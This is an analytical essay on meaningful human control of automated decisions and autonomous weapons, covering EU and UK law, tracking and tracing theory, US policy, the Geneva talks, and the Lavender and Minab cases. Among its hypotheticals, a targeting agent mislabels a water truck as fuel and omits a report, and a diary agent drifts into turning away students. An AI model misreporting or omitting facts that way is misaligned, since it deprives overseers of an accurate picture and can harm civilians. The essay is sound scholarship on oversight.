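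Sparrow can reply that on his account shared attitudes help to make an act disrespectful, so he isn't inferring a moral truth from a poll. The example of corpses supports him, but it also shows that the argument's conclusion can change when attitudes do. The Catholic Church forbade cremation until 1963, and many believers saw it as an insult to the dead. Most now see it as respectful. If people came to think that deciding by careful machine was more respectful, the same argument would support using machines.

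### The right to a human decision

Some legislatures gave people a right against automated decisions before philosophers had agreed on why people should have one. Since 1978, French law has forbidden courts to base a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

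The word "solely" seemed to exempt companies that supplied a score but left the decision to someone else. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. It argued that only the banks made decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the person would have no protection, because the bank can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would not count as having made a decision. In effect, the court treated the bank's heavy reliance on the score as delegation. In February 2025 the same court held that people may also demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

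In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. The change becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree.

The United Kingdom has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose replacement for Article 22 has been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it. British law has moved from a right not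 to have a machine decide towards a right to have a person review the result afterwards. Such a review may correct errors, but Susienka wanted someone to bear the weight of every grave decision, and only people who ask for a review will get one.

These laws also leave out much of what the philosophers had in mind. The EU regulation does not cover military operations, and criminal justice falls under a separate directive with a similar but weaker rule. Court cases under these laws are more often about loans and phone contracts than about prison.

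The law professor Aziz Huq argues in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) that there is no good general case for such a right. Susienka mistakenly cites the article as advocating one. Huq considers whether people decide more accurately, whether they let the person take part and give reasons, whether machines fail to treat people as individuals, and whether machine decisions harm others. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which people could enforce in court. A predictor of reoffending is calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 40 of every 100 people it scores at 40 per cent reoffend.

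Huq's proposal would give the man whom the probation service scores at 40 per cent something he can check, which is more than most appeals to dignity give him. It would help the bookkeeper less, because nobody can calibrate the choice between 24 and 36 months.

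## Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had used the British Act's word "meaningful" twelve years earlier, because almost every automated system involves a person somewhere.

In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be legal if the software applied the law of war properly. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, objected in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that the minister's promise needed more detail, since someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

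Article 36 named three requirements. The operator and the planners need enough information about the target area, why the system proposed a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes further attacks that each need to be considered separately.

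The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before there was an agreed definition. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. That left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, its choice of targets or each attack. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. By that description, no fully autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control, however well designed. The more usual definition is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which leaves open whether such a weapon could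 be under meaningful human control.

### In the loop, on the loop and in control

A person is "in the loop" if the system waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. These terms describe the person's place in a sequence of steps, but don't cover what the person knows or whether they have time to think.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person is in the loop, since no weapon fires without them, but they have no idea what they are shooting at. Article 36 (2015) likewise insists that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

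Horowitz and Scharre compare this person with a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also relies on sensors and computers for all information about the target and to guide the missile. But the pilot knows what the missile does, what the sensors can detect and what is happening in the battle, and uses that knowledge to decide whether to fire. At least 30 countries had systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, firing too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. People control such a system by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch it on, and watching it so that they can switch it off.

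From examples like these, Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

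Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners. The standard required a commander to be fully aware of the target area and to have a means of calling off the attack quickly. They replied that people have attacked places they could not fully observe since the catapult was invented, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They are right that the standard does not identify what is new about autonomous weapons. But armies have long used landmines too, so familiarity doesn't prove that people control a weapon well enough. CNAS (2015), the American think tank where both men worked, said in a statement to diplomats that the components of meaningful human control described how people control existing weapons and did not settle whether states should adopt the concept.

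Instead of "meaningful human control", the US Department of Defense has since 2012 required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement without having much control, for example by thinking hard before launching a weapon and then having no influence over what it does, although *Crisis Governance at the Joints* treats the two phrases as equivalent. The department's phrase also does not require anyone to judge each target, so a commander could satisfy it by judging the mission as a whole.

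### Guidance control

None of these definitions explains how a person must be connected to an autonomous machine to control it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on the philosophy of free will for an answer. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have causes, so they have to explain which causes leave a person in control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions.

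One condition for control is that the process behind the action responds to reasons. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone collapse in the street. He knows he should help but cannot make himself leave the house. His neighbour stays indoors to finish a film, but would have gone out if the film had been less exciting or the building had been on fire. The neighbour is responsible for staying in because the process that kept him there could respond to reasons, although it responded badly this time. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, so a person does not have to act on every good reason to be in control.

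The other condition is that the process is the person's own. A brainwashed man might respond to reasons very well, but someone else gave him his way of responding. People make a process their own by believing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. If you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you are responsible for the outcome because you know how coins behave.

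Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so the two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software, equipment and rules, not just to one person's mind.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. To be under meaningful human control, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement holds however many devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

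Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target. A system tracks P if two things are true:

- If P were the case, the system would register that children were present.
- If P were not the case, the system would not register this.

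The system must also respond to what it detects as people's reasons require. If the commander has reason to spare children, the system must hold fire when children are present. Getting the actual case right is not enough, because the system may be relying on the wrong feature. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It classified similar photographs correctly, but it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

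The tracing condition adapts ownership. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. The system's actions must be traceable to the understanding of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must:

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
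- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The condition requires the same person to understand a weapon's limits and accept responsibility for it. If programmers know the limits but think that only commanders will be held responsible, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

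Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, so a system could meet both and still not be under such control. They also don't think meaningful control guarantees good conduct, since people can control a machine well and use it for something terrible.

### Three systems

Suppose a naval officer fires a missile that homes on the largest radar echo it finds and cannot be recalled. The officer wants to sink an enemy frigate and harm no one else. If the frigate is the only ship for fifty kilometres, homing on the largest echo serves both aims. The missile cannot recognise a ferry, but the officer would not have fired with one nearby, so the officer and the missile together track the reason to spare ferries. In a busy strait, a ferry might cross the missile's path after launch and become the largest echo, and tracking would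 then fail. Tracing can hold in both places if the officer's training covered what attracts the missile, and an officer who fires in the strait anyway is accountable for doing so.

In 2016 a Tesla driving under its Autopilot system failed to distinguish a large white lorry from the sky, and its driver died in the crash. The driver was on the loop, since the car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. Tracking failed, however, because when he did not intervene, the car did not respond to his wish to arrive alive. Tracing may also have failed. The manufacturer understood the system's limits but told drivers that they were responsible, and the driver may have accepted this while overestimating what the car could do. In that case, no one both understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for its use.

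Suppose a language-model agent searches drone footage, radio intercepts and patrol reports and passes possible targets to a commander, who approves or rejects each one. It recommends the truck of the man delivering water. In its summary, the agent mislabels the cargo as fuel for fighters and omits a report that the village well is dry. If the agent would have recommended the truck whatever the cargo, it does not track the reason to spare civilians. Showing that it does track that reason requires testing whether its recommendations change when such facts change. The commander expects to answer for the strike but cannot tell what the agent left out or why. Tracing also fails if the developers, who know more about the agent, think that answering for the strike is the commander's job.

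The officer at sea may have meaningful control of a missile even though nobody can stop it, while the commander lacks such control despite approving every target.

Davidovic considers one reply that a human decision on the final target is enough, and another that human judgement during development and testing is enough. In the case of the truck, the commander's decision comes too late, because the agent has already selected which facts the commander will see. Testing could help more if developers changed one fact at a time, as in the war crimes experiment. They could also let the commander open the original reports and see which ones the agent had set aside. But a test cannot cover every fact that might matter, and a commander who reads all the reports is doing much of the work that the agent was meant to do.

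### Whose reasons, and how close to the action

The tracking condition refers to "relevant" human reasons without specifying whose, so they may belong to an operator, a designer, a legislator or society as a whole. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to order these reasons from proximal to distal. A driver turning right may want to leave the motorway, get home safely, and be rested for work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the intention to turn a proximal reason because it is simple and close in time to the action. The plan to get home is more distal, and laws and social values are usually more distal still.

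Obeying every command is not enough for meaningful human control. A car that accelerates whenever the driver presses the pedal tracks the driver's proximal reasons perfectly, but it may drive into something the driver wanted to avoid. More automation can therefore increase human control if it makes the car better at serving the driver's plan to arrive safely.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an illustration, that a car could follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. They imagine a driver who passes an accident and wants to go home. The law requires him to help, so the car pulls over against his will. They do not claim that every system should work this way, and in war the rule could be dangerous. Suppose an operator sees a man bathing and wants to call off an attack, but the general's plan is to kill every fighter in the valley. The weapon would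 attack because the plan is more distal. An army could avoid this with a standing order that any operator may stop an attack, which would be a more general norm than the plan. But somebody would have to decide to give mercy this priority, and they couldn't work that out from how proximal or distal each reason is.

Distal reasons matter even more for agents that take many small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good local reason, such as a full diary or a late request. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students, which the professor would never have wanted. Approving each refusal would not reveal the pattern, and would take so long that the professor might as well answer the messages.

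Baum and colleagues want people to write down such commitments in advance, in a "normative agenda". The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask a person. The professor then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. An entry for the commander's agent might be to keep a village's water supply working, since a series of strikes that each looked acceptable could destroy it. The method is better suited to managing a diary than to fighting a war, because the professor can apologise to the students for a mistake and revise the agenda before next week.

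### Good reasons or the reasons people have

Suppose the officer in the busy strait sees the ferry and fires anyway, thinking that hitting the frigate justifies the risk to the ferry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar unlawful attack. They say the weapon still satisfies tracking because it responds to its user's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp objects that this conflates two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against acting. The two differ when people are mistaken as well as when people are wicked. The belief that a truck carries fuel may move a commander to attack it, but if the truck actually carries water for a village, that fact is a reason not to attack. Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons because guidance control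 requires it. People with a severe addiction have motivating reasons for taking the drug, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

His correction creates a problem for the theory, which he sets out in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Tracking should help to show who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. It can do this only if the reasons that the system tracks belong to some people and not to others.
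3. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons.
4. So if one of those theories is true, tracking cannot show who is responsible.

For a utilitarian, the suffering a crash would cause is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and a stranger to prevent it. If a car responds to that reason, its response does not show which of them controls it. Defenders of the theory could reject utilitarianism, or return to motivating reasons and give up the support they took from Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to reject the first premise. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

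Baum and colleagues defend the original idea by appealing to roles. A professor has reasons to make time for students that a stranger does not have, and a commander has duties to a particular army and to the civilians near its targets. An agent that tracks those reasons is therefore tracking a particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. Appealing to roles also helps less when several people's roles overlap, as those of the developer, official, commander and operator did when the drone killed the water carrier.

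I think Veluwenkamp's revision is better, but it makes tracking depend much less on people. A machine that detected morally important facts better than any person could satisfy the revised condition, even if nobody involved had thought of those facts. Tracking would then require good performance, and engineers might one day fix a system that failed it. Only tracing would still require a person to be in control.

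### Turning the conditions into engineering

Engineers need a form of meaningful human control that they can build and measure. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to develop one in defence, driving and healthcare, and combines them in one framework. The framework starts with the machine and its user, then adds the designers, trainers, regulators and public who influence them. Manufacturers and regulators can improve control by changing the system or the training, while users and some machines also learn from experience. Calvert also requires safeguards in case part of the arrangement fails, which the original theory did not include.

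Calvert describes three policies for weapons from the work of Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. Under "boxed autonomy" a person confines the weapon to a set area and task. Under "supervised autonomy" people watch it constantly and step in when necessary. Under "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose choosing between levels of control with if-then rules based on the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task. A rule might allow a ship's defences to fire at incoming missiles in open sea but require a person to approve any shot near a harbour. Such rules are easy to check, but someone must still recognise which rule fits the situation, as we would expect from Kant's regress.

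Calvert and colleagues have also proposed a score for tracing in automated driving, based on how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. Any such score must reflect the requirement that one person meet both parts of the condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer scores 0.9 for understanding a system and 0.2 for accepting responsibility, while its user scores 0.3 and 0.9. Averaged across the two people, the scores are 0.6 for understanding and 0.55 for responsibility, which look tolerable. But if each person counts only for the lower of their two scores, the developer gets 0.2 and the user 0.3, so the highest score is only 0.3. Someone also has to decide what score is high enough, which depends on what the system could do to people.

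Other researchers study control by asking users about it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of people's behaviour in a partly automated car with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Both are useful because a driver who misunderstands the car may feel fully in control of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driving systems, and suggests similar interviews about software agents. It also recommends that organisations give people responsibility only for what they have the ability and authority to control, but notes that there is no strong evidence yet for this practice.

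### Control with no decision at the moment of harm

A system can satisfy both conditions even if nobody makes a decision at the moment of harm. The missile in open sea does, and a ship's automatic defences might. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell had argued that a person must always make a "near-time" decision to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because people can control an effect distant in space and time if the arrangement connecting them to it is good enough.

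They did not think the weapons of 2018 met the conditions for attacking without supervision in places like a modern battlefield. Such weapons could not reliably recognise civilians, or distinguish them from civilians who had apparently joined the fighting. But they allowed that future weapons might meet them, given better technology, suitable institutions and the right kind of operation. This part of the theory therefore sets only a capability limit.

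The tracing condition is harder to meet by improving the machine. The military lawyer Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons before an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure cannot make a commander understand an autonomous weapon. Before using one, a commander would have to consider how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone can switch it off, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. Several of these questions may be harder to answer for a more capable weapon.

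Control also weakens the longer a weapon operates. A commander who launches a weapon for ten minutes over a road may know roughly what will be there. After a month, families may have returned and the fighters may have left. The Hague Convention of 1907 dealt with an early version of this problem by requiring drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. UNIDIR suggests similar limits on time and place for autonomous weapons, but asks what would stop an army from reactivating the weapon whenever its time ran out.

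The theory therefore permits a good deal of automation. It would forbid the commander's untested agent, even though a person approves each strike, and could allow a weapon that kills with no one watching. It could also allow a program to sentence the bookkeeper, if the program responded to every purpose of punishment the legislature had laid down and an official who understood it well accepted responsibility for its sentences. People would then have meaningful control of sentencing, but no person would have judged the bookkeeper's case. Susienka's objection would remain, because it concerns what the bookkeeper is owed and not who controls the program.

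## Human judgement over lethal force in policy and in war

A commander must obey the law of war whether or not a weapon meets the tracking and tracing conditions. Three rules in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) seem to call for judgement. Distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians, and someone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to check a target, choose means of attack that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three rules.

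### What a proportionality assessment involves

Applying the principle of distinction requires judging what people are doing as well as recognising uniforms, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun that is firing is a lawful target on the way there, but one who bakes bread for the same gunners is not.

For proportionality, suppose the man by the truck is a fighter and the truck holds rockets. Three people are still near the house. The commander has three options, with invented figures:

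| Option | Chance of destroying the rockets | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large missile now | 95% | 1.2 |
| Small missile now | 70% | 0.3 |
| Wait until the truck leaves the village | 50% | 0 |

Software might estimate these figures better than the commander's staff could, and the figures can rule out an option. If waiting were as likely to succeed as the small missile, the commander would have to wait. But the figures do not determine whether 0.3 expected deaths is excessive for an extra 20 percentage points in the chance of success. That depends partly on whether the rockets would otherwise hit a town tomorrow or sit in a shed until the war ended, and even someone who knew that would have no fixed rate for exchanging civilian lives for military advantage.

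Lawyers who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian harm differently, and so might two commanders with different backgrounds. They settled on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. That standard allows a range of lawful answers, and a machine whose answers always fell within the range would satisfy it as far as results go. Lawyers who think the law requires a human being therefore rely more on its wording. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which they take to mean people.

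In a draft text of December 2025, which Davidovic quotes, diplomats working on autonomous weapons at the United Nations call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that such weapons comply with the three rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

### Arkin's case for the machine

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later articles, Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who used the US Army's survey of troops in Iraq, made his full case that machines could obey these rules better than soldiers. He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It also would not kill out of revenge for a dead friend, and it can combine more information than a soldier can before firing.

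Arkin also notes that people under stress fit new facts into the story they expect. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who were expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

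His design includes an "ethical governor", a component between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes actions. The governor allows the robot to fire only if its orders require the attack and no rule drawn from the law of war forbids it. It then compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and holds fire if every combination would cause too much harm.

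In Arkin's design, the limit on harm depends on how important the target is. People decide that beforehand, so they make the hardest part of the proportionality judgement before the robot sees the scene. The governor also depends on what the other software reports. If that software labels a load of water as fuel for fighters, the governor may correctly apply its rules to the wrong facts.

The Vincennes is good evidence about distinguishing civilian from military targets, where there was a right answer and the computer had data pointing to it. But Arkin's point that a robot has no need to shoot first applies equally to a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away, so armies can have that advantage without letting the drone decide. Remote pilots do need a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and they can't react as fast as a machine.

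Arkin does not claim that such robots are ready. He expected them to work alongside soldiers in narrow roles, such as dealing with snipers, and he supported a moratorium until they were shown to follow the law better than people do. He proposes treating the matter as a limit on what robots can do, and testing for that limit.

### The American directive

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It keeps the 2012 requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

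Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. Weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks do not need this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need it either.

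The directive allows weapons to attack without anyone approving each target, as long as the right officials have approved the weapon. Lawfare describes a widespread mistaken belief, even inside the department, that the directive bans certain kinds of weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official adds to the confusion by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

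After the 2023 revision, Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was still unclear what an "appropriate level" of judgement was and who would decide. It also noted that "shall", which usually marks a legal duty, had become "will". An unnamed official told campaigners that this followed the department's style guide and was not an intentional change.

Even the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is hard to apply. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains that the distinction depends on who judges the target, and that people still cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan's examples include Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can pick its own targets. The Pentagon's directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover an agent that only recommends whom to attack.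 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing that gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

### The order to revise it, and the Senate's version

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

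The memorandum suggests what Trump wanted. It sets a policy of speeding up the military's use of AI and requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The memorandum does not mention human judgement. A weapon could be controllable in this sense while attacking hundreds of targets that nobody had considered individually.

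Tsotniashvili argues in Small Wars Journal (2026) that "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". Some vagueness is hard to avoid, though, because shooting down a missile over open sea requires different judgement from attacking a truck in a village. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision after helping to define meaningful human control at CNAS, told NOTUS that the drafters wrote it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could write the human role in the use of force into law.

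The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the defence bill for 2027 that the committee finished on 10 June. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also spelled out some requirements:

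- human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or shut it down;
- fail-safe mechanisms must let people take manual control;
- the people in control must receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), a committee's draft would forbid using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft's list makes that phrase more definite than it was, but every item concerns what people can see and stop, and none covers how much anyone must consider before a strike. Congress may change the draft before it becomes law.

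The committee wants the department's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Existing guidance has not always had much effect. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten answers can't represent 300 projects. The unit that helps to teach the principles had also filled only three of its ten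 posts. In January Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. The target date for the command's first operations is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Nuclear weapons

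Governments have been more willing to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise is a treaty or includes a way to verify compliance.

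The Senate committee's bill would turn part of this into law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A week earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt it.

The word "informing" in the 2022 promise covers more than the launch decision. Stanislav Petrov, for example, only had to decide whether to believe a machine's report of an attack. If AI took over that work, a president could personally decide to retaliate while depending entirely on a machine's account of what was happening. Neither the Senate's ban nor the statement by Biden and Xi would prevent this.

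### The Geneva conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news service. They instead assigned a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or voluntary standards.

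The United States wanted voluntary standards. Russia objected to the procedure and said that existing law governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

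Russia is right that the three rules apply to any weapon, but a general rule against excessive harm doesn't settle whether a person has to assess the harm. Most of the governments at the conference thought the existing law was not designed for automated targeting. States have agreed on rules for particular weapons before, such as drifting sea mines.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules. Three days before the conference ended, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Under the consensus rule, any state can block a binding protocol again in 2028, so supporters of a treaty may have to negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters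 of a landmine ban did in 1997.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters, and that the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

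Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". They also said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter it killed.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the records of individual strikes, so the public evidence is the officers' accounts and the army's denial.

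If the officers' account is accurate, their check could have caught very few of the mistakes. Listening for a man's voice would not show that the army had confused him with someone of the same name. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, may have contributed, but the officers also said they were under orders to work quickly.

People, not a machine, set the limit of 15 or 20 deaths, and an army could apply the same limit using a paper list. Proportionality requires someone to compare the expected harm of each attack with its advantage, and a fixed allowance for a whole class of targets replaces that comparison with a rule.

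### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States used AI to help with targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people work at once and staff may prepare targets months ahead.

In the first days of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and reports that the military's apparently outdated data labelled the school as a military facility.

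These reports do not establish that AI caused the strike. Some coverage has gone further, and Davidovic cites an article whose headline calls AI the likely cause. To determine AI's role, investigators would need to know whether any AI system proposed or ranked the school as a target, what data that system used, and whether anyone checked how old the record was. Old data can mislead people even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases that did not show the embassy at its new address.

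Even if the mistake began in a database, AI could have contributed, because a faster process gives people less time to notice that a record is old. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. But a system that compared the record with recent satellite images might also have found the mistake, so the case doesn't show that less AI would have saved the school.

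### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that its AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology firm.

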